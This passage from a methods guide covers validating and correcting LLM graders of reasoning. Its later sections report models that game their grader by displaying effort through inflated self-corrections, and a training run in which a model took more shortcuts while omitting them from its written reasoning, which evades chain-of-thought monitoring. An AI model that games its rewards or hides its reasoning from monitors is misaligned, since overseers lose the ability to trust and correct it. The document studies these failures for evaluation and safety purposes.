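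The limit matters most for strong models because they make few mistakes. A grader can then agree with people on most items and still be poor at identifying the flawed ones.

| True rate | Grader's sensitivity and specificity | Agreement rate | Each human label is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 90% | 2.8 labels |
| 90% | 0.90 | 90% | 1.6 labels |
| 90% | 0.95 | 95% | 2.5 labels |

In the second row, the grader's agreement rate is no higher than the model's score, so the limit of two applies. In the third, the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit then rises to four.

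The experiments used multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot replies. With yes-or-no verdicts, the grader could cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probability for each answer helped somewhat, but the reduction was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

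The theorem allows larger savings when grading is much easier than solving the problem. This may be true for a grader that has a good reference solution or one trained on many human labels. For decompositions from the strongest models on hard problems, a doubling is a more realistic upper limit, and it is safer to plan for less.

### Comparing two models

When researchers compare two models, the grader's errors cancel only if they shift both pass rates equally. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 90% agreement can score one model up to ten points too high and the other up to ten points too low. Without further information, a ranking based on raw scores could therefore be wrong unless the scores differ by more than 20 points.

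High agreement doesn't prevent false findings, as the plain-writing rules example showed. In Arawjo's simulations, a biased grader with a kappa of 0.81 produced a statistically significant difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Fiedler tested the corrections on real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice exam questions and wrote out their reasoning. A grader saw the reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets.

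| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw grader | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from both models | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, labels from both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw grader scores confidently favored the wrong model, and the correction with shared calibration made the error much worse. The grader passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both models, at 0.395 and 0.348. Some of the gap in sensitivity may reflect flaws in Gemma's reasoning, because rejecting a right answer for bad reasoning counts as a grader error under the answer key. Either way, error rates measured on Qwen did not apply to Gemma.

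The arithmetic shows why sharing is so risky. If both models use the same sensitivity and specificity, the specificity cancels out of the difference between their corrected rates:

corrected difference = raw difference / *J*

The grader's J on Qwen's answers was 0.382, so the correction changes the raw difference from −12.7 to −12.7 / 0.382, or about −33. Dividing by J assumes that the grader shrinks a real difference. When J is positive, the division can't reverse the sign, so it can't correct a difference in the wrong direction.

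Fiedler also derives the error in one model's corrected rate when its calibration comes from another model:

error = [*t* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *t*) × (difference in specificity)] / *J* of the calibration model

For Gemma in biology, *t* is 0.766 and the differences are −0.242 and −0.047, so the formula predicts an error of about −46 points. The actual estimate was 24.4% instead of 76.6%, an error of −52 points. The other roughly 6 points probably come from chance differences between the calibration and test questions.

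PPI++ gave the right sign in biology, but its interval still excluded the true difference. With a grader this poor, the estimate depends heavily on the labelled sample, which may have favoured Gemma by chance. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, had different error rates, but PPI++ gave almost the same estimate with it (+13.7), which supports this explanation.

The mathematics results show the risk of relying on a significance test to justify sharing a calibration between models. The grader's J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Yet sharing the calibration produced a confident preference between two models that were practically tied.

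A raw comparison can also be right by luck. In law, the raw difference between the two models was +2.5 points and the true difference was +2.6, even though the grader put their accuracy at 72% and 70% when the true figures were 33% and 31%. It overestimated both models by about the same amount, so the errors nearly cancelled, but they might not for another pair of models.

The PPI++ results in the table used the same number of labels as the shared calibration, divided between the two models, so a good comparison doesn't always need more labels. Splitting the labels this way is the better default. Where possible, researchers should label both models' decompositions of the same problems, because pairing removes much of the variation caused by differences in problem difficulty.

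### Steps that come in chains

The formulas so far assume independent items, but steps from the same chain are correlated, so researchers need to treat the chain as the unit when they draw the sample and calculate the interval. If 100 labelled steps come from ten chains of ten, and the correlation within chains is 0.3, the PPI++ interval widens from ±7.7 points to about ±15.

The easiest solution is to score each chain by the share of its steps that the human passed and the share that the grader passed, and to apply prediction-powered inference to these scores. This estimates the average share of sound steps per chain, which can differ from the share of all steps that are sound. If both steps in one chain are sound and five of the ten steps in another are, the average per chain is 75%, but seven of the 12 steps (58%) are sound.

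When estimating the share of all steps, researchers can use a bootstrap to get a 95% interval. They draw labelled chains at random with replacement, draw chains from the rest of the run in the same way, and recalculate the corrected rate from all the steps in those chains. They must also recalculate the weight, or the sensitivity and specificity, since these are estimates too. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several chains answer the same problem, the researchers should draw problems instead of chains.

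Fiedler's analysis doesn't cover dependent items, but the procedure follows its rule that the resampling unit should match the evaluation's design. The procedure needs a fairly large number of labelled chains. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every test with fewer than 100 items. For smaller samples, using one score per chain and an interval based on the *t*-distribution is safer.

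To estimate how many whole decompositions are sound, researchers can turn the step labels into one verdict per chain, separately for the annotators and the grader, and correct the chain pass rate directly. This requires no extra labelling if annotators have already checked every step. A corrected step rate isn't enough for this estimate, because the number of sound chains also depends on how the flaws are spread across them.

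### What to report

In a checklist, Fiedler asks researchers to state what they are estimating, whether they corrected the estimate and by which method. They should also say whether the result concerns one model or a comparison, how large the calibration set was, and whether the models shared it. The checklist also calls for intervals for sensitivity, specificity, J and the difference in J between two models. Researchers should explain what variation each interval covers.

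*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard that covers the grading process in more detail. It applies to AI developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, but its questions about graders suit any subject. Under the standard, developers should name the grader model, describe any changes to it, describe the rubric, provide an example prompt, and say how many times the grader ran and how they combined the results. If they compared the grader with people, they should also report how many people took part, their qualifications, the level of agreement, and whether the comparison covered all the items or a subset.

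STREAM's criteria cover agreement between a grader and humans, but not correcting the grader's scores. Its model answer reports a rank correlation of about 0.8 between a grader and three experts on 192 responses, which would be the same if the grader scored everything too high. A developer can also get full credit without any validation by briefly explaining why there was none. The standard is therefore a good guide to describing a grader, but researchers also need Fiedler's items to show that the final score is right.

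For the invented run of 10,000 decompositions, a report that covers both lists might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of decompositions that are sound, corrected with PPI++ |
| Grader | Exact model version, no fine-tuning, one run per decomposition, prompt and rubric attached |
| Human labels | 100 decompositions drawn at random, one per problem; two mathematics graduates labelled each without seeing the grader's verdict |
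| Agreement between annotators | Kappa of 0.80 before they settled disagreements |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 (41 of 46), 95% interval 0.77 to 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 (38 of 54), 95% interval 0.57 to 0.81 |
| Youden's J | 0.60, 95% interval 0.44 to 0.75 |
| Raw pass rate | 60% |
| Corrected rate | 48%, 95% interval 40% to 56% |
| What the interval covers | Chance in which decompositions were labelled and graded, but not annotators' mistakes |

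A report that compares two models would give these figures for each, along with the corrected difference and the difference in J. If J is low or differs clearly between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and not picking the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

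## How far does a validation carry?

A validation is good evidence about the reasoning model, subject, grader and rubric it covered, and weaker evidence about anything else. When any of these changes, researchers should check the grader again. The most serious change is training a model on the grader's scores, because this pushes the model towards whatever the grader wrongly accepts. Even a grader that passes every check grades only the text a model writes, which may not show how the model reached its answer.

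| Change | What to label | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A new model writes the decompositions | A sample of its decompositions, both passed and flagged | People find more flaws than expected among those the grader passed |
| New subject or harder problems | A sample of the new material, using annotators who know it | The grader can't solve the problems itself |
| New grader version or prompt | Nothing, if the rubric is the same and the old test items are still usable | More verdicts change than on a plain rerun |
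| Training on the grader's scores | Samples from the start, middle and end of training | The grader's scores rise but other measures of quality do not |

### A new model or a new subject

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested graders on reasoning by four models in four subjects. Two experts had labelled more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning for signs that the model had not reached its answer in the way it described. The best grading method also looked for such signs. The table gives that method's F1 in per cent, with "unfaithful" as the positive label.

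| Model that wrote the reasoning | Logic | Factual questions | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2 | 52.6 | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7 | 50.9 | 41.6 | 42.5 |

The model that wrote the reasoning mattered more than the subject. The average over subjects falls from 74% for Llama to 47% for Gemini, while the average over models ranges only from 59% in mathematics to 67% in logic.

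Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write misleading reasoning that is harder to spot. But part of the fall in F1 may simply reflect that the two stronger models produced less unfaithful reasoning, since F1 drops when the items a grader is looking for become rarer. A grader that catches 80% of unfaithful items and wrongly flags 15% of faithful ones has an F1 of 76% if a third of the items are unfaithful, but only 60% if 15% are. To find out whether a grader transfers, researchers should compare its sensitivity and specificity on each model's reasoning, not its F1. Those rates can also differ between models. In Fiedler's biology test, error rates measured on one model badly distorted the estimate for another.

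A small first check is to have people label 50 of the new model's decompositions that the grader passed. In the invented table of 100 decompositions, 6 of the 78 that the grader passed were flawed. At that rate, 50 passes should contain about four flawed ones, and nine or more would turn up only about 1% of the time. Finding nine or more could mean that the grader misses more of the new model's flaws, or just that the new model makes more of them. Distinguishing the two also requires labels for decompositions that the grader flagged, which would also show whether an unfamiliar writing style triggers false alarms.

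A grader's passes can be less reliable on a new subject even if its error rates stay the same. In biology, Shen and colleagues found that 20% of the reasoning was unfaithful on a familiar kind of question and 74% on an unfamiliar kind. Suppose a grader passes 90% of sound decompositions and rejects 70% of flawed ones. If the share of flawed decompositions also rose from 20% to 74%, the share of flawed items among its passes would rise from 8% to 49%.

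The error rates often change as well, especially on problems that the grader can't solve. The rubric may also need new rules. For example, a biology solution relies on many recalled facts, so the rubric should specify which of them need support.

### A new grader version or prompt

If the grader changes but the rubric stays the same, researchers can run the new version on the old test items and compare both versions against the existing human labels. Only the items on which the versions differ help to show which is better. Suppose they differ on 12 of 100 items, and the new version agrees with the human labels on nine of these and the old one on three. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so this is only weak evidence for the new version.

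If the new prompt changes what counts as a flaw, for example by accepting obvious gaps, annotators have to relabel every item that the change could affect.

A provider may also change the model behind a grader without announcing it. Researchers can detect this by regrading a fixed set of items every few weeks. If about 4 of 100 verdicts normally differ on a rerun, 15 differences suggest that the grader has changed.

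A grader's success in one use doesn't validate it for another. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, trained a model on a grader's scores and then repeated the training with other graders. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B replaced GPT-OSS-20B, the trained model's average accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 71.0%, still above the 69.0% from an earlier method. But the researchers checked only GPT-OSS-20B against human annotation. Training averages over many scores, so it can tolerate random errors that would make a grader unsuitable for filtering individual decompositions.

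### Training a model on the grader's scores

In Xie and colleagues' method, each mathematics problem has a short rubric. An item may describe a step the solution should contain, a common mistake, or an especially good approach. The grader decides whether the solution matches each item and identifies the relevant step, which training then rewards or penalises.

To check the grader, two of the authors labelled 664 rubric items from 100 solutions, ten from each of ten points in training. The researchers also had the grader assess ten solutions ten times each.

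| | Grader and people | Grader and itself |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the solution matches the item | 89.3% (kappa 0.76) | 98.3% |
| Which step the item concerns | 80.7% | 99.7% |

The 80.7% agreement covers only items for which both the people and the grader named a specific step. On these, the grader disagreed with people about one time in five but almost never changed its own answer, so most of the disagreements are systematic.

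This design is better than validating the grader once before training, because it keeps sampling as the model changes. But the paper pools all ten points into one figure, so readers can't distinguish constant agreement of 89% from a steady fall from 96% to 83%. Each point has too few labels to trace the trend in detail, because the uncertainty with 66 items is about seven percentage points either way, even if the items are independent.

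Comparing the first half of training with the second would work better. If items from the same solution have a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±6 points, so a ten-point fall would be clear. The researchers could calculate the difference from the labels they already have. In a new study, annotators shouldn't know which stage of training a solution comes from, or they may look harder for tricks in the late ones.

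The kind of disagreement matters more than the amount, because training favours solutions that the grader scores higher than people would. Researchers should therefore track how often the grader gives credit that people would withhold. Suppose 5% of flawed solutions have a feature that always makes the grader accept them, and the grader catches 90% of the rest. Its specificity is about 0.86. If training raises the share with that feature to 60%, specificity falls to 0.36, even though the grader treats each kind of solution as before. A calibration set with 20 flawed solutions from before training would contain about one with the feature.

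Xie and colleagues describe a likely example. After a model was trained with an earlier method, which gives the whole solution a single rubric score, its solutions to 30 competition problems contained an average of 25 self-correction phrases, compared with 0.9 before training. The researchers think the model learned to display effort because the rubric gave credit for it. After training with separate rewards for each step, the average was 15. Their evidence on repetitive looping is less clear. By their definition, 48% of solutions looped after training with the earlier method and 27% after training with step rewards, but 57% looped before any training.

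Researchers can watch for such tricks without human labels by comparing the grader's scores with a measure not used in training, such as accuracy on new problems. In the labelled sample, solutions with right answers contained 74% of the recommended steps, compared with 25% for those with wrong answers. If rubric scores kept rising while this gap shrank, the model would probably be learning to exploit the grader. A wide gap is less informative, because the grader's input includes the solution's final answer and the rubric items often include the correct result.

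### Reasoning that annotators cannot check

All these checks need reliable human labels. In mathematics, models now write proofs that most annotators can't follow and that even specialists may need days to check. Researchers can test the annotators by planting known flaws in some of the items. If the annotators find nine in ten of the planted flaws in undergraduate proofs but only four in ten in research proofs, their "sound" labels on research proofs are weak evidence that those proofs are correct.

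A panel of specialists can do better if it discusses every objection instead of taking a vote. If each of three specialists has an independent 40% chance of noticing a flaw, a majority will notice it 35% of the time, while at least one will notice it 78% of the time.

Two specialists who work separately can also estimate how many flaws they both missed, using the same method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four flaws are found by both, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. They have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both specialists are more likely to find the easy flaws.

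More people can annotate a proof if they have a reference solution to compare it with, but open problems have no reference solution. Annotators who can't follow a proof that takes a different route from the reference should be able to answer "can't tell". Otherwise, their labels will measure how closely the proof resembles the reference instead of whether it is valid.

Formal proof checkers can do part of the work. A person or a model translates each step into a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks whether the step follows from the earlier ones. Steps that pass are valid as translated, but a failure may mean either that the step is wrong or that the translator couldn't formalise it. A specialist should therefore look at the failures before anyone counts them as flaws.

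The main danger is in the translation. If the translator supplies the missing hours in the walking example, the checker will accept a complete argument that the original text doesn't contain. Similarly, a formal proof of the final theorem doesn't validate the written steps, because it may use different ones. People who can't judge a proof can often tell whether a translation has added or changed something, so checking a sample of translations is a good use of their time.

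Formal checkers cover the steps that translate easily into formal language, and reference solutions cover problems that someone has already solved. Researchers should therefore report what share of the material has reliable labels, and not assume that the grader's error rates on that share apply to the rest.

### Sound text and the model's actual reasoning

A model might guess "no" on the walking question and then write five sound steps to support it. The decomposition would deserve full marks for validity and coverage, but it would not be faithful, because the model didn't use those steps to reach its answer.

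In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether breaking questions into parts makes reasoning more faithful. They compared three ways of prompting a model:

- Chain of thought: the model reasons in one continuous text.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model writes subquestions and answers them, still in one text.
- Factored decomposition: the model answers each subquestion in a separate context.

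The researchers cut the model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, then checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on the reasoning text. They also biased the prompt, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or by giving examples in which the right choice was always (A). A model that follows such a hint but gives other reasons for its answer is not reasoning faithfully.

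Factored decomposition did best on these tests of faithfulness, but chain of thought gave the most accurate answers. Chain-of-thought decomposition fell between them. Factored decomposition answers subquestions in separate contexts, which probably explains much of this trade-off. A model given only "How fast does a person walk?" can't follow a hint in the original question, but it also can't use any helpful details there.

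The model in that study is long obsolete, so the trade-off may be different today. The edit tests are still useful, but they measure whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the reasoning is sound. They can also mislead, because a capable model may correct the inserted mistake and rightly keep its answer.

### Can a grader recognise unfaithful reasoning?

Shen and colleagues compared 11 ways to detect unfaithful reasoning, including edit tests like those of the 2023 study. Graders that read the text did best overall, partly because of how the researchers made the labels. Nobody could observe the models' actual reasoning, so experts labelled visible signs of unfaithfulness, most often skipped steps (24%) and selective explanations (20%). A grader can look for the same signs, but an edit test measures something else, so when it disagrees with the label, it isn't clear which is right.

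The experts agreed closely, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.97, but these figures describe the final labels, after the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Agreement about visible signs also doesn't help with the hardest case, in which a model invents a flawless justification for an answer it reached in another way. Both the experts and the grader will call that justification faithful.

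The benchmark does show that faithfulness and correctness are different. Of the 790 solutions with right answers, 185 (23%) had signs of unfaithfulness, while 189 (48%) of the 393 with wrong answers had none. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, a grader that looked for wrong steps did worse than the one that looked for unfaithfulness. Papers don't always distinguish the two. The "faithful reasoning rate" of Xie and colleagues is the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps, which measures soundness.

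### When the reasoning is not on the page

Training can widen the gap between the text and the actual reasoning while the text seems to improve. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

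| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Shortcut-related terms in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the omissions. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

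A grader that looked for mentions of shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training and 64% at the end. Human annotators reading the same text would have missed the same shortcuts, so they could still have agreed perfectly with the grader. Google could see this drop only because it also examined the solutions.

OpenAI reports a milder outcome after mistakenly grading the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage.

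The two results may differ because the training rewarded different things. According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, rewarding the text can be harmless or even helpful if writing high-scoring reasoning also leads the model to a better output. In tests on inserting backdoors into code and tracking coin flips, the researchers' framework predicted how different pairs of rewards would affect monitoring. Google's penalty looks like a harmful case, because the model could do best by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it. Xie and colleagues' rubrics mostly reward steps the solution needs, so they are probably closer to the helpful case, despite the extra self-corrections.

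Reasoning can also become less visible even when training doesn't penalize the text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Unwritten reasoning improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity (better text prediction before any fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

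draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are linked, and urges all the leading developers to publish figures on both. Control over written reasoning also differs between models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of it than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

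A high score from a coverage grader like Google DeepMind's therefore shows that the text contains a complete argument, but not that the model used it. To investigate whether it did, researchers can have the model answer the same problems without written reasoning. If accuracy hardly falls, the model may not have needed the text, and edit tests on a sample of decompositions can help show whether it used the text anyway. If accuracy falls sharply, the written reasoning probably contributes to the answer, although it may still leave out something else that influenced it. More human labels on the text won't show whether the model used it, because annotators have only the same information as the grader.
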